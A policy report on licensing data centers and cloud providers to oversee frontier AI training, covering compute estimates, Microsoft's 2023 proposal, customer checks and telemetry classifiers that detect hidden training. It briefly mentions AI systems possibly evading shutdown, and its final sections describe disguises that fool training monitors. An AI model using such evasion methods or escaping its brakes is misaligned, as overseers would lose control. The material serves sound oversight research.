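# Licensing data centers and cloud providers as gatekeepers of frontier AI training

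## Compute, clusters and what a data-center license would govern

In the debate over how to govern advanced AI, a data-center license is government permission to run a very large group of AI chips. In most proposals, the license holder would have to know who its customers are and report their largest jobs to the authorities. Stricter versions would also require it to refuse jobs that lack official approval. Microsoft proposed a license of this kind in 2023. Other proposals, and some existing rules, impose some of these duties without a license.

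A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Producing one usually takes a very large training run, in which computing hardware is used continuously, often for months. Only a limited number of places have enough compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) for such a run, so whoever controls those places may be able to detect a planned run and stop it.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

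In training, a model makes predictions about batches of data, and after each batch software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. More of this computation has reliably produced more capable models, so developers have kept buying more of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute used in training doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers spent more and used more chips for each training run.

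The chips used to train a large AI system each handle a share of the model or the data and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. With current technology, these chips must be in the same place, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). A cluster is a group of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. A data center is the site that houses the chips and provides power and cooling, and it may hold several clusters.

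### The size of a training run

Two units look alike here. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip or a cluster is a rate, in FLOP per second. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues connect the two with a formula:

size of run = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and growth of AI, estimates that large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed.

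Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, achieving 40 percent of it for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

One such chip working alone at the same efficiency would need about 4,900 years. Efficiency is the least certain term in the estimate. At 30 percent, the run comes to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50 percent, to 7.8 × 10^25. For comparison, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

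Sevilla and colleagues also give a second way to calculate the figure, which is to multiply the number of operations the model performs on each training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. A developer has those numbers, but a company that rents out raw chips normally doesn't and must calculate from the hardware instead. It knows the speed of its cluster before any customer arrives, but it can only work out the size of a run from how long and how efficiently the customer used the chips. A threshold in FLOP per second is therefore easier for the company to apply than one in total FLOP, though total FLOP is a better guide to what kind of model the run will produce.

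### The largest clusters in 2026

Epoch AI compares sites in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, an Nvidia chip whose peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers (and about half that on the more precise 16-bit numbers, close to the round figure in the example above). These were the five largest AI data centers by computing capacity in late November 2026, on estimates that Epoch AI builds from satellite images, permits and company disclosures:

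| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

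A single AI data center can cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion and of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave $35.8 billion in August 2026, when the site was about a quarter smaller than in November, and projected $58.0 billion for early 2027. All of these are outside estimates. For power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

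If all of Colossus 2 could work on one job at the speed and efficiency assumed in the example, it would finish that 90-day run in about 29 hours. In practice, operators divide such sites among many jobs and users, but the comparison shows how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be little more than one percent of the largest site, and would cost between $0.6 billion and $0.9 billion at the average cost per H100-equivalent of the two Colossus sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling every nine months over a longer period, with hardware cost and power needs doubling about once a year.

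### From chip maker to model developer

Producing an AI model involves a chain of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. A data-center owner supplies the land, building and power connection, and an operator runs the cluster for its own use or for customers. An operator that rents computing power to others is a compute provider. It often rents this power as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means that customers run their own software on raw computing power they access over the internet. Some compute providers are hyperscalers, the few companies with very large worldwide clouds, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips. The model developer is the last company in the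 chain.

At the Helios campus in Texas, nearly every one of these roles belongs to a different company. Galaxy Digital owns the site and registered a further $1.3 billion building there in November 2026, and its filings show 526 megawatts of computing capacity for CoreWeave, as Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026) reported. CoreWeave owns the chips, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft as their user. A law that licensed "the data center" would have to specify which company it covered, because Galaxy controls the building while CoreWeave controls who can log in. Heim and colleagues aim their proposals at the legal entity that owns and operates the computing, rather than at the physical location.

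In other cases, one company fills these roles. Meta owns the chips at Prometheus and trains its own models on them, so it has no customer to check. By contrast, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those partners can also be competitors. SpaceXAI develops its own models, yet in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, a $12.9 billion cluster, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A duty to check customers would require SpaceXAI to check a competitor. Heim and colleagues want any such scheme to cover companies like Meta too, so that none can avoid it by calling its own training "internal" use.

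### The case for compute as a control point

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, who compare compute with the other things a developer needs, above all data and algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they need industrial buildings, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town. Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can cut off a user's access, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or data set. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. It also comes from few suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips when they wrote. They also argue for acting during training and not only afterwards, because a finished model is a file that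 thieves can steal or its developer can publish, and a single copy runs on so few chips that regulators would struggle to find it.

Epoch AI's work is decent evidence for the first of these properties. *AI data centers* records that by September 2026 Epoch AI's researchers, with no power to compel anyone, had covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. (The rest is not necessarily hidden, since they focus on large and recent sites.) But a satellite image of a cooling plant does not show whose model is training inside. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that data-center owners would have to monitor and report how customers use their computers, which would reduce privacy. They also warn that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that some dangerous specialized models need little of it, and that control over compute could concentrate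 power. Whether a determined developer could evade such control is a separate dispute.

### Licensing the developer, the model or the compute

A government designing a licensing system has to decide what to license. A developer license would permit a company to build frontier models at all, perhaps once it had shown that its staff and security were adequate. A model license would cover a single system and could be required before training, before release or both. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues suggested that companies report training runs above a very high threshold and possibly, in future, apply for a license for each run, which would be a model license granted before training.

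An operator license is permission to run a cluster above a set size, and its holder may never have trained a model. It would cover relatively few companies. Heim and colleagues point out that each large provider serves several AI firms, and far fewer companies can host frontier training than run banks. But it would cover more uses of compute than the other two licenses, because a hardware threshold applies regardless of what the hardware is for. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and a cluster used only to answer chatbot queries or rank advertisements could also exceed the threshold.

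The licenses can also depend on one another. The tasks that Heim and colleagues suggest for compute providers include restricting customers who lack a developer license and declining to deploy unlicensed models. In both cases, the provider enforces a license requirement that applies to someone else. A rule that operators must refuse unapproved training runs therefore also needs a system for approving runs. Without one, an operator could check names against a sanctions list but would have no official decision about the run to enforce.

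### Four duties that often travel together

Proposals tend to bundle four duties, and a government could impose any of them without the rest.

Registration is the simplest requirement. The operator tells the government a cluster's location and size, but nothing about its users.

Requiring operators to identify their customers extends oversight to the people using the compute. The requirement is modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) duty in banking, under which a bank verifies who a customer is, judges the risk and watches for suspicious activity. An operator can make these checks without sharing the results. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases operators should keep the results private and hand over records only when existing law requires it, for instance in response to a warrant.

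Reporting large runs means telling the government about a particular job without waiting to be asked. Someone has to apply the formula above, but it need not be the operator. Whittlestone and colleagues propose that AI companies report their training runs and that compute providers check their customers. If both had to report, a regulator would have two figures for the same run and a reason to ask questions when they differ.

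Only a refusal duty requires the operator to stop a training run. The operator must deny compute to a run that lacks the required approval, or cut it off if it has already begun. Heim and colleagues note that airlines have a comparable set of obligations to keep passenger records, verify identities and, in specified cases, deny boarding. But an airline can check a passport at the gate, while an operator has to recognize an unapproved training run from the outside, and a customer might split the run between providers or describe it as something else.

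### What a license adds to a legal duty

A legislature could write all four duties into an ordinary statute. Operators could then open clusters whenever they liked, and the authorities would penalize those that broke the rules, most likely with fines. Under licensing, an operator may not start until the government gives permission. The license can set conditions, such as a standard of security against model theft, and can require the operator to admit inspectors if it wants to stay open, though an ordinary statute can provide for inspections too. The government can also revoke the license. Bank charters work this way. In the United States, a firm cannot accept federally insured deposits unless it holds a charter as a bank, credit union or thrift. Heim and colleagues cite bank charters as a possible template for security rules.

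Withdrawing a license is the strongest of these powers and probably the hardest to use. Doing so at the Abilene site would idle $31.2 billion worth of equipment and cut off OpenAI, even if only Oracle were at fault.

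## Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license AI data centers

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress that developers of the most capable AI models should need a license. A week later Microsoft, which ran the data centers where OpenAI trained its models, endorsed the idea and proposed licensing data-center operators as well. The proposal appears in the policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented in Washington on May 25.

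The license comes up under two of the paper's five points, one on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and one on the most capable models, whatever their use. Microsoft seems to mean a single license, although the two purposes could lead a regulator to license quite different data centers.

### From applications down to data centers

Microsoft describes AI technology as a stack. Applications such as ChatGPT sit at the top and send requests to a trained model. Software that speeds up the model's training and use sits below it, and the data center is at the bottom. For regulation, Microsoft reduces the stack to three layers (applications, models and infrastructure) and proposes different duties for the companies at each layer.

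Microsoft's 2023 proposal calls for little new law for AI applications. Laws against racial discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, still apply when a bank uses an AI system, so the main task is to give existing regulators the expertise to apply such laws to AI.

At the model layer, a small group of "highly capable" models would need a license from a new agency. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs and assess the risk of dangerous capabilities. Experts inside and outside the company would test each model before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Microsoft suggests initially using a threshold of training compute to decide which models need a license. It expects better algorithms to make that threshold obsolete, and wants to replace it quickly with a test of what a model can do. Data center operators would find such a test harder to apply, because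 they can estimate how much compute a customer has used but normally can't measure the abilities of a model still in training.

The infrastructure layer would have its own license, held by the operator of the data center.

### Enforcement "one layer deeper"

Microsoft presents the operator license as a way to enforce the model license. It writes that effective enforcement means going "one layer deeper in the tech stack" to the data centers where developers build and run their models. It argues that these sites are "an effective control point" because they supply the huge amounts of computing power, specialized chips and sophisticated engineering that highly capable models need.

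The paper's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them west of Des Moines, Iowa. The supercomputer had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. In *Governing AI*, a recording of his launch speech, Smith said that everyone was talking about GPT-4 but nobody had asked where it was made.

Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft warns that anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can easily move them from country to country. Microsoft doesn't link this warning to the data-center license, but the link strengthens its case because a regulator can still find a data center after losing track of the weights. Sastry and colleagues made a similar argument at much greater length the following year.

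The argument for licensing data centers is stronger for training than for deployment. According to Microsoft, GPT-4 runs for users in data centers in several countries and doesn't need the specialized infrastructure that was required to build it. A license meant to catch unapproved deployment would therefore have to cover more data centers, many of them less specialized.

### What an operator would have to do

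Microsoft compares the operator license with the regulation of telecommunications networks. To get one, an operator would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and potentially show that it complied with export controls. These conditions don't depend on what models customers train. The paper doesn't define safety architecture, but it probably means the means of intervention described below.

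Once licensed, the operator would have continuing duties, which Microsoft describes as "worth considering":

- It would protect models from attack, partly by exchanging information about threats with the developer and a regulator.
- It would know the customers who access a model, at least where the use is sensitive.
- It might report to a regulator any use of compute that looks like a large training run.
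- It would help to enforce export controls as governments extended them.
- It would be able to intervene if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure went wrong.

The duty to report training runs is the most relevant to gatekeeping and the most tentative. Microsoft gives it one sentence, in the discussion of customer checks, and offers it as "one possible approach".

### Safety brakes for critical infrastructure

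The duty to be able to intervene comes from the paper's proposal for "safety brakes", named after the device that catches an elevator when its cable breaks. The government would first define which systems are high-risk. Microsoft suggests those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. A system that balances a power grid would probably qualify, while the utility's customer-service chatbot would not.

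Developers would build in a way to disengage or deactivate the system, and the organizations using it would test that this worked. Such systems could run only in licensed infrastructure, where the data-center operator could intervene separately if the first method failed. Microsoft expects the system's operator, the infrastructure provider and the regulator to coordinate closely. It doesn't explain who would decide that the data-center operator should intervene, or what would run the grid afterwards.

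This part of the license does not depend on the size of a training run. Software that manages a city's water supply might need only a few servers, and the utility might own them. Microsoft accepts this and says such organizations could build their own AI infrastructure and qualify for a license themselves.

The paper also addresses the objection that a sufficiently capable AI system might work around its brakes. Microsoft replies that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested the early 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that neither could evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The company acknowledges that this might not hold for later models and calls for continued testing.

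### KY3C: know your cloud, customer and content

Microsoft sums up several of these duties as "KY3C", an extension of the know-your-customer rule in banking. The three Cs are cloud, customer and content.

"Know your cloud" reverses the banking rule by having the customer check the supplier. The developer of a powerful model would have to know the cloud on which it runs, which in practice means using a licensed data center. This is the most important of the three rules for controlling training, since it would direct developers to sites that a regulator supervises. But a developer willing to train without a license would presumably ignore this rule too, and catching that developer would then depend on what the data center operator noticed.

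The "know your customer" rule would apply to whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether that is the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. Microsoft describes these customers as the people "accessing the model", which mainly means users of a finished system. The rule as written doesn't clearly cover a company that rents 20,000 chips to train a new model, because that company isn't accessing an existing one.

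"Know your content" would require labels on AI-generated video and audio. It places no duty on data centers.

### Training, testing or deployment?

It is unclear how far the license would make operators gatekeepers of training, because the paper describes the license's scope inconsistently. One heading limits it to data centers used for "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, while the chart that summarizes the scheme says "training and deployment". The broader reading is more plausible, because the paper's main example of a control point is the Iowa site, which Microsoft built for training. But if a legislature copied the heading, an operator could rent out a cluster for training alone without a license. The chart also lists compliance with export controls as a basis for the license, whereas the text qualifies this with "potentially".

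Microsoft also doesn't state a duty to refuse customers who lack a license. It writes that operators with customer checks in place "can help regulators get comfortable" that developers hold the right licenses, but it doesn't say that an operator must ask to see a license, or what it should do if the customer has none. An operator would want a clearer legal basis before cutting off a paying customer, although one could argue that a duty to refuse is implied, since there is little point in checking for a license and then ignoring its absence.

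Reporting runs wouldn't fill this gap, because the report would go to a regulator "for further investigation" and the job could continue in the meantime. That might be acceptable for a three-month run, but not for one that a very large cluster could finish in about a day.

The paper gives no minimum size for a licensed data center either. Microsoft defines the sites by the models they host, so an operator might have to find out what its customers were doing before it knew whether it needed a license. A hardware threshold would avoid this problem but cover many more clusters. The paper also proposes no penalties and no procedure for withdrawing a license. These omissions leave open how much power the license would carry, though Microsoft calls its proposals "early ideas" and a policy paper needn't be as detailed as a bill.

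### Who could qualify

Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it could be accused of self-interest for asking the government to make developers use licensed clouds. It doesn't mention this objection, but it says developers would have "several vendors from which to choose" and could also build or operate their own infrastructure if they met the same standards. For AI used in critical infrastructure, it says the licensed operator need not be a hyperscale provider like Microsoft.

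These assurances cover who may apply for a license but not what it would cost to get one. Microsoft writes that licensing would "ensure" a choice of vendors, but the number of vendors would depend on how many could afford to comply and how quickly the agency handled applications. The paper estimates neither. The option to build data centers is also worth less to developers that rent them, as OpenAI and Anthropic still did in 2026.

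### Smith's Senate testimony

On September 12, 2023, Smith testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The senators had just published a framework for AI legislation that included licenses for developers of high-risk AI. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported their framework and again called for licensing data-center operators.

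The testimony was firmer than the May paper in some places. Smith wrote that developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". He also made customer checks part of the operator license, so that data centers wouldn't unknowingly run AI applications for criminals, though elsewhere in the testimony he said only that such checks "might be appropriate" for sensitive uses. But the testimony dropped export compliance from the license conditions, along with the idea that operators might report large runs. Developers might still have to give notice of their own runs, but a regulator would have no operator reports to check those notices against.

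In the transcript in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith whether the license would cover training a model, selling it or deploying it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared it to aviation, where authorities certify a new airliner after it is built and before an airline may fly it. Developers might have to tell an oversight body when a training run began and ended. Under that scheme, most training runs would need no approval, so a data center operator would have nothing to check before a run started and no grounds for refusing it.

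Ossoff also asked about less advanced models. Smith imagined an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well and needs few chips, but could help someone create a dangerous virus. He called this a "conundrum" and said that Microsoft was trying to build safeguards into its data centers so that such models could run there without causing harm. Those safeguards are a weak answer to his example, because a model that needs few chips can run outside Microsoft's data centers.

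William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that no company or nation controlled a chokepoint in AI development. He said that most models would fit on a large USB drive and that developers who couldn't train in the United States would train elsewhere. He therefore wanted to regulate the use of models and not their creation. Microsoft had also pointed out how easily models cross borders, but still saw data centers as the place to enforce a license. Which view is right depends on whether developers could find comparable clusters in countries without such rules. Nvidia had an interest in the answer, and its dominance of the AI chip market weakened Dally's claim that no company controlled a chokepoint.

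Blumenthal wanted customer checks to cover people who rent computing power. He said that most AI companies rent from cloud providers, and that a provider leasing out a supercomputer should make sure the customer isn't the Chinese army. This is closer to a check on training than anything in Microsoft's description of KY3C. Smith suggested also using the license in trade policy. If the United States had some doubts about a country, it could still let Nvidia export chips there, provided they went to a trusted company with a licensed data center and a duty to know its customers. US export rules later moved in this direction.

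### The Indian and British editions

Microsoft also adapted the blueprint for other countries. The Indian edition of *Governing AI*, from the second half of 2023, repeats the section on data centers almost word for word, including the idea that training runs might be reported. That idea's absence from Smith's testimony is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft had abandoned it. The edition's main addition is a call for countries to recognize one another's safety certificates for AI systems, but it does not propose the same for data-center licenses.

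The UK edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI*, from about 2024, condenses the five points into a few pages and leaves out most of the operator's duties.

| | May 2023 paper and Indian edition | Senate testimony, September 2023 | UK edition, about 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for highly capable models | Yes | Yes | In the chart only |
| License for data-center operators | Yes | Yes | In the text for critical infrastructure; more broadly in the chart |
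| Export compliance as a condition | Possibly | Not listed | In the chart only |
| Customer checks | For sensitive uses | Part of the operator license | As a general principle |
| Operators report large runs | "One possible approach" | No | No |
| Second brake for critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these cuts may come from condensing the text, but one is harder to explain that way. In the original paper, Microsoft wrote that highly capable models would require "new regulations and licensing". In the UK edition, the same sentence includes only "new regulations", even though the chart on the previous page still shows licenses for both models and data centers.

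## Customer checks by cloud providers: the research designs of 2023 and 2024

In its blueprint, Microsoft asked data-center operators to know their customers but didn't specify which customers to check or what to find out about them. Five months later, the policy researchers Egan and Heim (2023) filled in much of this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, designing a check for customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. In March 2024, they and six co-authors made the check part of a larger scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Cloud providers would also protect models, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules.

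Neither design has the provider read a customer's code or data. Both therefore depend on how much a provider can learn from the outside.

### A threshold for checking customers

Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers whose total compute, counted in FLOP, reaches a threshold, which would exempt most cloud customers. They suggest starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so companies training such models could afford the administrative costs.

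Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. It might have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It could also rise if regulators or society became better at handling the risks.

A provider would often know about a large run before it began. AI chips are scarce, so customers who want thousands of them must request them in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. If the contract didn't fix the amount of computing, the provider would count chip-hours as they accumulated and issue warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

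### Identity, ownership and risk

Egan and Heim adapt the know-your-customer rules from US banking law, including the requirements to identify a customer's ultimate owners, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity to the government.

A company seeking above-threshold compute would supply its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would verify all this against government registries. Ownership matters because a company that can't rent compute in its own name could set up a shell company to do so.

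The customer would also explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would watch for use that didn't fit the explanation. Several things could mark a customer as high-risk:

- The customer appears on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that face export restrictions.
- Its owners, board members, internet addresses or data traffic suggest strong links to a country of concern.
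- The source of its money is unclear.
- It asks for far more compute than developers typically use for the leading models of the day.

A request for a record amount of compute would flag any company attempting the largest training run yet, even a well-known American one. That may be deliberate, since Egan and Heim want the government to have early warning of sudden advances.

The provider would report customers who matched the government's high-risk profile. For other customers above the threshold, it would keep records of the compute it supplied or refused, in case investigators needed them later. A regulator would therefore not automatically receive a list of every large training run.

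Egan and Heim also want providers to refuse some customers, on grounds set by other rules. They recommend that the Commerce Department bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List without an export license. If the government made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, providers could also ask for confirmation that a customer was complying before granting access. A new unit at the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend a violator's service. Egan and Heim want it to impose substantial fines early, because US banks widely neglected their reporting duties until regulators began to punish them.

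### Why control rentals as well as chip sales

When Egan and Heim wrote, US export controls limited sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because it would take customers away from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own supply.

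They also argued that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips. Once a chip has left the country, the US government can't take it back or decide who uses it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A provider that rents out chips can see how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. The government could therefore allow small rentals and restrict large ones. In a companion submission, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan added that a provider can restrict access by country only if it checks its end users well enough.

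This advantage disappears if customers move to providers outside the scheme. Egan and Heim accept that unilateral US rules could cause this over time, and they want allied countries to adopt the same checks. Congress was still debating the issue in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, wrote that leaving cloud access unregulated lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing. Without something like Egan and Heim's checks, though, the cloud companies would hold most of that information, not the government.

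### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues ask more broadly how a provider could help enforce AI rules, and they describe four roles it could play.

As a *securer*, the provider would protect the models that customers train and run on its machines. This requires guards and locks, up-to-date software, and secure networks. Heim and colleagues judged that good existing practice would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggested a higher security standard for providers that can host frontier training.

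Providers would have the least new work to do as *record keepers*, since they already collect most of the relevant information for billing and maintenance. If something went wrong, investigators could use the records to trace who had trained the model. Regulators could also receive summary figures on request.

A *verifier* has to compare the records with what the customer has declared. If a customer reports that it is training several small models, each below the threshold, the provider would look for signs that the chips were working on one large model. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for the rest. Before giving a developer access for a large run, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government of it.

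As an *enforcer*, the provider would slow, limit or stop a customer's use of compute. Closing an account is technically easy, but blocking a particular model is hard because a provider generally can't identify it without seeing the customer's code or data. The United States also lacked a legal framework for enforcement, and the cloud rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 dealt only with foreign customers. Heim and colleagues write that the government would need formal rules on who may use compute at a given scale, a way to send instructions to providers and a clear division of authority. They also want an appeals process.

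### What a provider can see from outside

Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they already collect. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Often, with false details |
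| Number and type of chips, network layout, hours billed | Yes | The largest run the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
| Chip and memory activity inside a server | Some providers | Whether the job looks like training, and how much computing it did | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
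| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the customer is building | – |

A cloud provider has more difficulty getting information from inside a server when the customer rents "bare metal", meaning a whole machine on which the customer controls all the software. The provider still has information from running the network and billing the customer.

The bill alone gives an upper bound on the size of a run. Take the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The provider would bill for 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours. At 3,600 seconds to the hour, the customer could have performed at most:

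43,200,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The run in the example took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP because the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, a figure that doesn't appear on a bill. A provider could assume the usual 30 to 50 percent, which gives 4.7 to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is an estimate rather than an upper bound. The choice could decide whether a rule applies. This customer would exceed the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI if the provider used the upper bound, but not if it used the estimate.

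The bound also includes everything else the customer did with the chips. Egan and Heim note that developers make many trial runs, so their total use may be two to four times the compute of the final training run. The customer may also have done no training at all.

The same arithmetic shows how much time the warning levels would leave. At peak speed and with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the customer with 20,000 chips would reach the 50 percent warning on day 29 and the threshold on day 58. A customer using all of Colossus 2, the largest site in late 2026, would go from the warning to the threshold in a little over nine hours, so the provider would have to finish its checks before giving the customer access.

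None of this information shows what a model is for, what data the developer used or what the model can do. Two developers who use the same chips for the same time get the same bill, even if one trains on customer-service chats and the other on virus genomes. Some newer chips offer "confidential computing", which might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

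### Telling training from use

A provider that knows the maximum size of a job still has to work out whether the job is training a model or running a finished one to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. Chip use typically varies more during inference.

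Researchers had already trained classifiers, programs that sort jobs by their measurements. Heim and colleagues cited one that was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten kinds of model. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data center, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on only a few types of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to the government. In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed reliable classification among the field's unanswered questions.

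Two experiments in 2026 produced better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200 data-center chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and mislabeled about 3 percent of the samples from other work as training.

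The classifier can distinguish training from inference more easily because training takes more computation. During inference, a chip only computes the model's output, while during training it must also work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the output. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their own classifier with 20 types of disguise, such as slowing the chips or mixing training with inference. On types it had not seen, its accuracy averaged about 95 percent. That fell to between 43 and 87 percent when they designed the disguise with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but no test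 used more than eight chips.

Their method also works only if nobody falsifies the readings. An ordinary cloud customer can't easily do so, because the provider controls the underlying machine. A customer renting bare metal might be able to, and an operator hiding its own training certainly could. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an operator would require tamper-resistant hardware.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

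Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on examples of the others. It then caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth combined inference with LoRA, a light form of training that updates only a small set of numbers. The classifier caught this disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule that checks for a brief dip in power when the model updates. They designed the rule for this disguise, so the result is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. Failing to detect LoRA matters less for frontier training, because developers mainly use it to adapt existing models.

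A regulator would need many such probes, physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site. Measuring the power use of a whole data center would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a detector can pick out the rhythm of one large training job among smaller ones. Its power data comes from a mathematical model, so the method still needs a trial at a working site.

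Power measurements may also help to estimate the size of a run. In a September 2026 experiment, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a researcher trained small models on two old Nvidia V100 chips and estimated the FLOP from outside. The best version had a median error of 10.4 percent. Deliberate disguises raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to be right at a threshold of 10^26.

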